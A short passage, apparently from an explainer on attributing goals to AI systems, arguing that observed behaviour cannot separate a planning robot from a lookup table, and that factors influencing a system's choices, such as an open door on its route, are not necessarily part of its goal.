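Behaviour alone also can't distinguish the planner from the 64-entry table in this scheme, because "fewest steps to the storeroom" fits the moves of both. And a system doesn't necessarily value everything that influences its choices. Schwarz points out that rain is a reason to carry an umbrella, although what you care about is staying dry. Similarly, an open kitchen door gives the planner a reason to go through the kitchen only because the storeroom is on the other side. An engineer who mistook the open door for part of the robot's goal would expect the robot to keep the door open after delivering its last parcel.
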